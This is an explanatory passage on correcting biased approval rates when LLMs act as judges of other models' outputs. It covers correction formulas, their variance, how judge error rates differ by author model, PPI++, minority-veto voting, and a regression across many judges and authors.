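Checking helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles, where testing a proposed solution can be much easier than finding one. It helped less on questions of fact, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

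### Correcting a biased approval rate

Sometimes nobody needs a verdict on each output, only an estimate of how many are correct. A lenient judge can still provide one if its hit and false-alarm rates are known. Let a be its approval rate and p the true share of correct outputs. The judge approves a share H of the correct outputs and F of the incorrect ones, so

a = pH + (1 − p)F = F + p(H − F)

and therefore

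p = (a − F) / (H − F)

For example, if the typical judge of programming feedback approves 94% of a model's feedback, the estimate is (.94 − .75)/.21, or 90.5%. If it approves 92%, the estimate is 81.0%. A two-point change in the approval rate changes the estimate by almost ten points because H − F is only .21. If H equals F, the approval rate contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

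The approval rate needs no correction when p equals F/(1 − H + F), because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. This value of p is about .95 for the typical judge, so the judge's raw approval rate was nearly right for the original feedback but would be about 36 points too high if true quality were 50%.

H and F come from a limited number of outputs that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

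[a(1 − a)/n + p²H(1 − H)/m₁ + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (H − F)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs with human labels. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. When most outputs are correct, the result is much more sensitive to errors in H than in F. For the typical judge, overestimating H by .02 lowers the quality estimate by about 8 points, while the same error in F lowers it by less than 1.

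Human labels may be more useful without the judge. Suppose people label 200 pieces of feedback and find 185 correct, and the typical judge then grades an unlimited number. The corrected estimate of the share of feedback that is correct has a 95% margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone has a margin of about ±4 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If it makes each kind of error 10% of the time, the corrected estimate is more precise than counting when between 17% and 83% of the outputs are correct, and less precise outside that range. If H − F is below about .71 (a d' of about 2.1), counting is always more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

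Correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six models in the same order as people did in 86% of random splits of the data, but the corrected estimates did so in only 46%, because the labelled set was small. When Lee and colleagues used four times as many labels, the corrected estimates matched the human order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never matched the human order, and correction raised its figure to 37% even with the small labelled set.

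### When the judge's rates change

The correction is most attractive when a team labels one set of outputs and reuses H and F for later ones. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of correct outputs changes, as long as H and F stay the same. This condition is demanding for self-grading, because upgrading a model changes both the judge and the errors it has to find.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same judge's H − F can differ depending on which model wrote the answers. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. On biology, Gemma 4 had an H − F of .18 for Gemma 3's answers and .53 for Qwen's. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither model's family, showed a similar gap (.09 against .38), so family resemblance was probably not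 the cause.

The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Gemma 4 as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw approval rates | −3.8 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same H and F for both models | −5.7 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate H and F | −0.8 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | −0.8 | +13.7 |

On biology, the raw approval rates favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction nearly doubled that model's apparent lead. The corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval, from −34.1 to −11.7, was far from the true difference. Because the correction uses the same H and F for both models, F cancels out of the comparison. The correction then only divides the raw difference by H − F, so it can magnify a difference in the wrong direction but never reverse it.

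Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval on biology was wide, from −64.1 to +34.6. PPI++, an alternative method, starts with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of the model's answers. It adjusts that share by the difference between the judge's approval rate on all the answers and its approval rate on the labelled ones, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. On biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. It also needs new labels for every model.

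Checking whether H − F differs between models is sensible but not enough. On mathematics, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were almost equal.

### Letting a minority of judges veto

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to estimate the quality of programming feedback from 14 lenient judges, starting with combining their votes. A simple majority was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points for the six models with human labels, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of these verdicts reduced the maximum error to 4.8 points, and counting feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges rejected it reduced the error to 2.8 points.

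This "minority veto" sets a stricter threshold on the number of approvals, but it was still lenient, approving 95.5% of valid feedback and 69.1% of invalid feedback. Its estimates were accurate largely because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out at this base rate. With the same rates, the veto would approve 85% of the feedback from a model whose true quality was 60%. The true quality of the six models ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to set the threshold at four, and they report the error on the same six models.

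### Estimating every judge's rates at once

The second method applies the correction formula to all the judges and authors together. Each judge's approval rate for each author should equal F + p(H − F), where H and F are specific to the judge and p to the author. With 14 judges and 14 authors, there are 196 approval rates, from which a regression estimates 42 unknowns.

Approval rates alone can't determine the models' true quality. A judge with H = .96 and F = .75 would approve 94.4% of the feedback from a model with a true quality of 92.5%, and 93.2% of the feedback from a model with a true quality of 86.5%. A judge with the same H and an F of .54 would produce the same two approval rates if the models' true quality were about 96% and 93%. Adding more judges doesn't remove this ambiguity, because H and F can be adjusted for each judge. Human labels are needed to set the scale. Without them,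 the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points. With complete labels for one model's feedback, it matched the best vote, and with labels for five models, it had an error of 1.2 points on the sixth.

The regression's 1.2 is an average over the six choices of which model to leave out, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors, so the regression's advantage is smaller than it looks. The regression also assumes that each judge has the same H and F for every author, which was probably not quite true even here. At its average rates, the veto would have overestimated GPT-4's quality by about 5 points. That is more than its reported maximum error, so its rates for GPT-4's feedback seem to have been different.

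Labelling the feedback from five of the models took people about 200 hours. Jain and colleagues suggest that labelling only the items on which judges disagree might reduce this time, but the 26% of invalid items that all 14 judges approved would then go unlabelled.
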